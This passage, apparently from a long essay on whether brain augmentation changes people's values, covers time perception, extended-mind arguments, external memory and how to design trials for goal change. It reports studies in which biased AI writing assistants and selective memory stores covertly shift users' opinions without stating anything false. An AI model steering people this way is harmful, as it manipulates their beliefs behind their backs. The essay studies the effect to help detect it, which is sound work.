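which is the standard formula for delay discounting. Lucci (2013), in *Time, Self, and Intertemporal Choice*, argues that the gap between felt and calendar time might explain all such departures from a constant rate. *Looking ahead*, which used real payments, warns that researchers who ignore this gap will mismeasure how people discount. But how long next year looks from here is different from how much thinking a person could fit into it. Studies of people's internal clocks come closer to the effect of a faster brain.

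*Quantifying the contribution of individual variation in timing to delay-discounting* (Lukinova and Erlich, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of two people, Alice and Bob, who wait ten minutes for lunch. Bob's internal clock runs faster, so the wait feels like twenty minutes to him, and he decides that lunch wasn't worth it. He seems less patient than Alice, though he minds each minute he feels no more than she does.

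In a test of this idea, 50 students estimated and produced intervals of 3 to 64 seconds and chose between smaller immediate payments and larger delayed ones. When the delays lasted seconds and the students had to sit through them, the speed of a student's internal clock explained an extra 8% of the differences in patience, but only among the 26 students who did both kinds of task in the same period. Clock speed explained nothing when the delays lasted days.

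George, Moll and colleagues (2026) found no link in a larger study, *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, which tested 226 people online. People with faster internal clocks were no less willing to wait, whether the delays were imaginary or real ones of up to 16 seconds. In the one borderline result, for imaginary delays, they were more willing to wait. George and colleagues suggest that tracking time as it passes and imagining a future reward are separate processes, and that the second may depend more on working memory.

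These studies could easily miss an effect, because people's natural clock speeds differ so little. Suppose clock speeds typically vary by 15%, while discount rates vary by a factor of three for other reasons. Even if everyone discounted purely by experienced time, the correlation between clock speed and impatience would be only about 0.13. A study of 50 people would usually fail to detect that. The results from 226 people are mild evidence against such a correlation, but we can infer little from them about a brain running ten times as fast.

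Changing how time feels within the same person is a more direct test. Han and Jung (2025), in *Parahippocampal–ventromedial prefrontal cortex functional coupling mediates the association between subjective time perception*, showed people scenery moving from left to right, the direction they read in, and time seemed to pass faster for them. The experiment also linked felt time to discounting, but the change was again much smaller than a tenfold speed-up.

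People may not judge delays on a fixed time scale. In Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, 63 students chose between coins now and more coins later, with delays of seconds in some tasks and days in another. The study estimated that, on average, a reward lost half its value after about 33 seconds in the task with verbal offers and delays in seconds, but after about 52 days in the task with delays in days. The most impatient students in one task still tended to be the most impatient in the other.

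In a further experiment, people treated seven days much like one week, so the students weren't simply ignoring the units. The students seem to have adjusted to the range of delays they were offered. When they switched from days to seconds, they were more willing to wait in the first few choices, as if the seconds still seemed short by comparison. Having to watch a clock may also have made the short delays more unpleasant than days spent doing other things.

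People also discount a delayed reward less when they are told the date it will arrive than when they are told how many days away it is. Bröder and Krauß (2026) suggest in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* that this may be because dates seem closer. People judged a period ending on a stated date to be shorter than the same period given in days, by about 17% in one experiment and 7% in another.

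A woman with a faster brain might therefore adapt to her new circumstances and be no less patient about calendar years than before. She might also agree to wait until next March for a reward but refuse to wait "ten years of your time", even though both describe the same day. The 3% example assumes a constant discount rate per experienced year, which people don't reliably have.

### Otto's notebook

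A written list is probably the oldest way to enlarge working memory. When the forgetful person in the earlier example switches to option B with a list in front of her, few people would worry that the list has changed her values.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that such tools can be part of a person's mind. They imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at a museum on 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers thought Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

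Clark and Chalmers did not think that every written note counts as part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts its contents without checking. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this last condition was necessary.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, an implant that stores facts does the same thing as a notebook, only faster. That is reassuring to the extent that notebooks don't change people's values. But it also means that anyone who edits Otto's notebook is editing his mind. Clark and Chalmers even suggested that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's desires.

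Robert Rupert objected that human memory doesn't behave like a notebook. For example, learning something new can interfere with what a person already remembers, whereas adding an entry to a notebook doesn't change the old ones. This difference makes the notebook safer for a person's values, because an entry does nothing until someone reads it, while new memories in the brain can affect her thinking without her noticing.

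One commenter on TsviBT's overview called memory and calculation "plug-ins", in contrast to the core of a person's thinking. Another asked whether a calculator and a scratchpad connected directly to the brain would count as an amplification method. This commenter already gave parts of programming projects to ChatGPT to free working memory for the rest. A third thought conscientious people with good note-taking software already had about 80% of the possible benefit. If so, outside memory is safe partly because it adds little to what people can already do.

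The boundary between plug-ins and the core is less clear in practice. A calculator that multiplies two prices does not affect what its owner wants. But a program that summarises a long report has to select the parts that matter, and a person who reads only the summary relies on the program for part of her understanding of the report.

### What people stop remembering

People remember less when they expect a computer to store the information. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner asked people to type 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the statements later recalled more than those who thought it would save them. In another experiment, people recalled fewer than a quarter of the statements, but about half the time they could name the folder that held a statement.

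Saving information can also free mental capacity. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found in 2015 that people who saved one list of words before studying a second remembered the second list better than people who hadn't saved the first.

People rely more on external memory when it is easier to use. In 2021 Sandra Grinschgl and colleagues had people copy patterns and varied how hard it was to look back at the original. When looking back was easier, people did it more and copied faster, but remembered less in a surprise test. People who had to rely on the original as much as possible, but knew a test was coming, remembered almost as well as those who relied on it less. So people could still form the memories if they had a reason to. A direct connection to the brain would make looking things up easier still, and people who had one would probably remember even less without it.

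Storing most facts outside the head has little to do with values. It could matter more for what a person knows about her friends. Suppose a woman stores everything her friends tell her, including that one friend's mother is ill. She can look it up, but it may no longer come to mind when she walks past the hospital. She might do less for her friend even though she cares just as much.

Relying on external memory also leaves people open to interference. Evan Risko and colleagues secretly added a word to lists that people had saved on a computer. Participants rarely noticed the first time this happened, and they tended to remember the added word as part of the original list.

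### Stores that choose what to show

Otto's notebook is a passive store because it returns only what he looks up. A selective store, such as a phone that gives reminders, picks what to bring to its owner's attention and when. One commenter on TsviBT's overview proposed a much more active version, in which an AI model would have a month's recordings of what a person had seen and heard and could interject in her conversations through earbuds.

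A selective store would solve the problem of the friend's mother, since it could bring up her illness at the right moment. It could also change people's choices without containing anything false. Suppose a store holds ten true facts about a job offer, five in favour and five against, all equally important. Its owner can keep four in mind. If the store picks facts at random, she is as likely to lean one way as the other. If her current employer has trained it to show her four facts against the offer, she will always lean towards staying.

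### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI programs that suggest the next words as people write are a good test of this, because they show people ideas while they are thinking. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested such programs in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some received suggestions that favoured the tests, about 24 words at a time, which they could accept by pressing a key.

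After the experiment, people who had written with the AI's help held opinions nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written without help. The effect was weaker in another group, who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which suggests that people were not just responding to new information. The experiment comes close to comparing a passive store of information (the list) with a selective one (the AI).

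Opinions also differed among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. This evidence is weaker because those people chose to reject the suggestions and might already have differed from the others.

The second experiment avoided that problem by measuring people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used the AI assistant again moved towards its position, while those of the comparison group did not. Most users thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Warning them about its bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

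Warnings may work better when people know that someone is trying to persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans in conversations about economic policy. It was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. Some of the warnings said that its training favoured the party the person opposed, which is a stronger reason for distrust than an unspecified bias.

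In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how the suggestions affect people while they write. They interviewed 19 people who were watching replays of their own writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Writers began judging whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of asking themselves what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

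People who received suggestions took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time judging the suggestions. They also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. Most of those interviewed felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the AI offered. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it in their text, and so wrote about a topic the AI had picked.

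This looks a lot like the job offer, in which true facts fill the available space and leave no room for others. Williams-Ceci mentions a similar explanation, that biased viewpoints become easier to bring into working memory. If so, people's opinions would have changed without their final values changing, and might change back once they considered the other side. Alternatively, people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, and that change might last longer. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

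A biased AI can also affect judgements that have little to do with values. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or happy, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. Working with a biased AI also made their own judgements more biased. They had no stake in whether the faces were sad, so the AI probably made them worse at judging faces without changing what they wanted.

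A memory store connected directly to the brain could influence a person more than a writing assistant does, because she might be unable to tell its suggestions from her own thoughts. Writers can see which words come from the AI. Even so, two of the writers said that after the first few sentences, they began to accept suggestions without reading them in full.

By then, the assistant met three of the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for Otto's notebook: it was always there, it was easy to use, and the writers trusted it without checking. It didn't meet the fourth, because the writers hadn't accepted the ideas before the assistant offered them. That condition may not be necessary for a store to count as part of a person's mind, but it does much to protect the person's values. Without it, whoever trains the store can add to what the person thinks about, and the person will treat the additions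 as their own memories.

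## How to test an augmentation for goal change

If a woman can't tell a device's additions from her own thoughts, she may not notice that it has changed what she wants, so asking her is not enough. A better test would compare her choices with those of people without the device, and with what she would have chosen before she got it.

### A trial of a working memory enhancer

Suppose researchers are testing an implant meant to enlarge working memory. They test every volunteer's memory and values several times before surgeons give them all the implant. The researchers then switch it on in a random half of the volunteers, without telling the volunteers which half they are in. In a drug trial, they would use a placebo instead of a switched-off implant.

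The volunteers then make simple and complex choices. A simple choice contains one trade-off, such as whether to take €10 if a stranger loses €8 as a result. A complex choice adds seven or eight other consequences to the same trade-off. For some of the complex choices, the unenhanced volunteers get a written list of the consequences, help with the sums and as much time as they like.

Finally, the researchers switch the device off for a day, explain to each enhanced volunteer why she chose as she did while it was on, and ask whether she accepts the choice. This is the closest they can get to consulting her earlier self. The device may have lasting effects, so they should also have her work through some of the same problems before the operation.

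In this table, "agree" and "differ" compare the enhanced volunteers with the unenhanced ones.

| Test | Only capacity changed | The device changed goals directly | Goals changed later, through learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex choices, first weeks | Differ | Differ | Differ |
| Simple choices, first weeks | Agree | Differ | Agree |
| Simple choices, years later | Agree | Differ | Differ |
| Complex choices when the unenhanced have the same analysis and enough time | Agree | Differ | Agree at first, differ later |
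| Earlier self, after an explanation | Accepts the new choice | Rejects it | Accepts early choices, may reject later ones |
| Simple choices with the device off | Agree | Agree again | Still differ |

### How each sign can mislead

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choices alone can't prove what anyone's goals are. The table therefore relies on assumptions, mainly that lists, explanations and extra time help people see what they want without changing it.

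Even a simple choice can change when a person's goals have not. With a larger working memory, someone might accept a €100 bet she used to refuse, just because she now also had her lifetime earnings in mind. A simple choice can also fail to reveal a real change in goals. Hardly anyone would make a stranger lose €1,000 to gain €1, and someone who came to care half as much about strangers would still refuse. Researchers should therefore look for the amount of money at which each person changes her mind.

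If the researchers write the analysis, they may leave out a consequence that only the enhanced volunteers would think of, and the two groups will then differ even if they have the same values. The enhanced volunteers could write it instead, but if their goals have changed, they may select facts that favour their new goals, much as the biased writing assistants did. It would be safer to have each group write an analysis and give everyone both.

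An earlier self may accept a choice because the explanation was persuasive. To check for this, researchers could give her equally polished explanations of choices her augmented self never made. If she accepts 80% of the real choices and 75% of the invented ones, her acceptance is weak evidence that her values haven't changed. She may also reject a choice that follows from her own values, because she dislikes the conclusion or doesn't understand the argument.

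A later self's approval is even less informative. Suppose a woman used to give a tenth of her income to charity and now gives almost nothing. She says she used to be sentimental and is glad to be thinking clearly now. She would say this whether she had discovered that the charities were useless or had stopped caring about the people they help, because either way she would be judging the change by her current values. Patients may even feel that a treatment has made them more themselves, a possibility that *Becoming more oneself?* considers in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder treated with deep brain stimulation. Regret would be more informative, since a person who regrets a change still has some value that it conflicts with.

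Before the operation, volunteers could write down which changes in their values they would welcome and which they would consider a loss. But people ordinarily outgrow some of their values, and few 50-year-olds would defer to the values they held at 20. Researchers should therefore ask the unenhanced volunteers to write the same lists, and see how often they too depart from what they wrote.

Slow drift is harder to detect. If a device moved people's concern for others by 0.03 standard deviations a year, the shift would be negligible after a one-year trial but would reach 0.6 standard deviations after 20 years. By then, many of the unenhanced volunteers would probably have asked for their devices to be switched on, leaving few people to compare the others with.

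### How steady the measures are

Researchers check a measure's test-retest reliability by giving it to the same people twice and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's relative positions stayed the same. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.8 as a sign of good reliability, but most measures of preference have lower correlations.

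Tasks that measure risk preference are the least reliable. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from about 579,000 people. In tasks such as choosing between lotteries, only about 25% of the variation between people's scores was not due to random error, compared with about 60% for questions about how willing people are to take risks or how often they take them.

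Measures of patience are more reliable on retest. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) found an average retest correlation of 0.67 for the discounting of delayed or uncertain rewards. For games about sharing and cooperation, *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations of about 0.6 over six weeks but only 0.36 over four months.

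Value questionnaires ask people more directly what matters to them. Lechner, Beierlein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Four Higher-Order Values in Schwartz’s Theory*, tested 17 questions that cover openness to change, attachment to tradition and security, concern for others, and personal success. Scores a year apart correlated at 0.65 to 0.69. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation may be real change, since people's values can move a little in a year.

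Difficult tasks may be especially unreliable. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, followed households in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. People's answers to survey questions about social preferences were very stable, but their choices in risk experiments at different times were almost unrelated. Chuang and Schechter suggest that the experiments may have been too hard for the participants, whose median schooling was five years. A memory enhancer could make such tasks easier, so the enhanced group's scores might become more consistent even if nobody's preferences changed.

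Reliability matters less for a group's average than for one person's score, because random errors partly cancel out. But an average can hide changes in opposite directions. If a device made half its users more patient by 0.3 standard deviations and the other half less patient by the same amount, the average would stay the same. The retest correlation would fall only from 0.67 to about 0.64, a drop that a small trial could easily miss.

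A reliable measure may still measure the wrong thing. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 across all the pairs of risk measures they compared. *Variability in repeated economic games* cites a meta-analysis in which behaviour in economic games had a correlation of 0.14 with social behaviour outside the laboratory. However, *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* found that cooperation was stable across settings and over time in more than 7,000 people from four countries. A trial should use several kinds of measure and name the main ones in advance, so that researchers can't pick whichever gives the answer they want.

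### Separating preference from noise

The lists of lotteries showed that fewer errors can look like a new attitude to risk. Statistical models can help by estimating preference and choice noise at the same time. In the model of Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, the value of a gamble is

U = EV + β × SD,

where EV is its average payout, SD is how widely the payouts vary, and β is the person's taste for risk, which is negative for someone who dislikes it. The chance of choosing gamble *y* over gamble *x* is

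Φ((U(*y*) − U(*x*)) / θ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and θ is the amount of noise. As θ grows, the person's choices approach a coin toss.

Suppose a woman picks the riskier gamble 45% of the time in one pair and 55% of the time in another. If an enhancer halves θ, these figures become about 40% and 60%. If it makes her more cautious instead, they might become 40% and 50%. A test that used only the first pair couldn't distinguish the two effects.

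Olschewski and Rieskamp used the model to study time pressure. In one of their two experiments, 43 current and former students chose between gambles with either 30 seconds or 2 seconds to decide. Across the two experiments, people took more risks when hurried, but in the model this came mainly from less consistent choices, with no systematic change in their taste for risk. Slightly more people also used simple rules, such as comparing only the worst outcomes. An enhancer could have the opposite effects, so a trial's model should allow for changes in how people decide as well as in their preferences and errors.

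These models treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* reports that a model with varying attitudes explained people's choices better than one with stable attitudes. A man might want to be generous on Monday and stingy on Tuesday. If a device made him equally generous every day, the standard model would count the change as less noise, when in fact his wants had become steadier. Researchers could look for this by asking him the same questions several times a day over several weeks.

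### Asking people who know the participant

A spouse or close friend can notice changes that no task measures. In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.47 between people's ratings of their own values and other people's ratings of them, nearly as high as for personality traits. That is enough agreement to make such reports useful, but not enough to rely on them alone.

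Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, questioned 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Relatives of 17 patients said the patients had become more likely to act without thinking, whereas the patients reported no significant change in this. However, the two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly when the researchers compared them directly. The study also had no control group, and it made so many comparisons that some would probably be significant by chance.

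Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023), in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, reviewed 48 Parkinson's patients about 16 months after deep brain stimulation surgery. The patients were slightly better than before at repeating strings of digits, a common test of working memory. Their families rated their personalities as worse than before, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The patients and their carers considered the mental changes tolerable given the benefits. The study had no control group, and the patients also took less medication after surgery and had practised the memory test, so we can't attribute either change to the stimulation.

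Relatives and patients can also notice different things. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 17 patients and their close relatives looked back on changes since deep brain stimulation. The patients most often said they had become less outgoing, while the relatives most often said the patients had become more anxious or moody. Asking relatives before the operation as well would be better, because they wouldn't have to remember what the patient used to be like.

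Standard questionnaires may miss subtler changes. *Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that some changes that damaged patients' relationships were found only in long interviews. Interviewers should not know whose device is on. Relatives may guess that it is on because the participant's memory has improved, so researchers should ask relatives for their guesses and check whether those guesses explain their answers.

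### Why finding no difference is not enough

A small trial that finds no difference doesn't show that a device leaves values unchanged. Suppose 20 people have the device on and 20 have it off, and afterwards both groups have the same average score for concern for others. The 90% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −0.5 to +0.5 standard deviations, so the device could have made people considerably more or less caring, and chance could have hidden the change.

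In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) explains how to provide evidence that a difference is small. Because no test can show that a shift is exactly zero, researchers first decide on the smallest shift that would matter, say 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. They then test whether they can reject a shift of +0.1 or more, and whether they can reject one of −0.1 or less. If they can reject both, they conclude that any shift is smaller than 0.1. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1.

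The choice of 0.1 is partly arbitrary. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used the same threshold for lack of a better basis. At that size, a random enhanced person would score higher than a random unenhanced person about 53% of the time, a difference nobody would notice in daily life. But six upgrades that each moved a person's values by 0.1 in the same direction would move them by 0.6 in total.

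### About 1,700 people in each group

If the true shift is zero, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2(z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β/2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / Δ<sup>2</sup>,

where Δ is the smallest shift that matters, α is the chance of wrongly declaring the groups equivalent, and β is the chance of failing to declare it when they are. With a 5% error rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. For a Δ of 0.1, this gives 2 × 2.927<sup>2</sup> / 0.01, or 1,713 people per group.

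That figure applies to a shift measured against the spread of people's scores. Random error widens the spread, so the same change in an underlying preference looks smaller. If only a quarter of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the preference appears as 0.05 in the scores, and the trial needs four times as many people.

| Smallest shift in the preference that matters | People per group with a perfect measure | With reliability of 0.67, as for discounting | With reliability of 0.25, as for risk tasks |
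|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | about 100 | about 275 |
| 0.2 | 429 | about 640 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 1,713 | about 2,600 | about 6,900 |

Implant and stimulation studies are far smaller than this. Pham and colleagues recruited 40 patients for a study designed to detect a change of half a standard deviation. The study of the memory prosthesis that used picture categories had 14 patients, and the two small studies of brain stimulation had 30 and 10 participants. Even the school trial in Mainz, with 572 children, would have been too small.

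If the true shift were 0.05, showing that it was below 0.1 would take more people, about 4,900 per group even with a perfect measure. A trial would also have to test more than one value, which could raise the number further. If each of the four values in the questionnaire had an independent 80% chance of passing, all four would pass only 41% of the time.

Better design can reduce the number of people needed. Adjusting for scores from before treatment reduces it by about 45% when those scores have a correlation of 0.67 with scores after treatment. Testing the same people with the device on and off could reduce it further. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 860 people in total could be enough to rule out a shift of 0.1 in the scores. But this would only detect changes that disappear when the device is off. A woman who had learned to love fugues would love them with the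 device on or off, so the test would find no difference.

Pooling many small trials is probably the most practical approach for implants. Reaching 1,713 people per group would take about 86 trials with 20 people in each group. Every trial would have to measure the same values in the same way, starting before the first operation.
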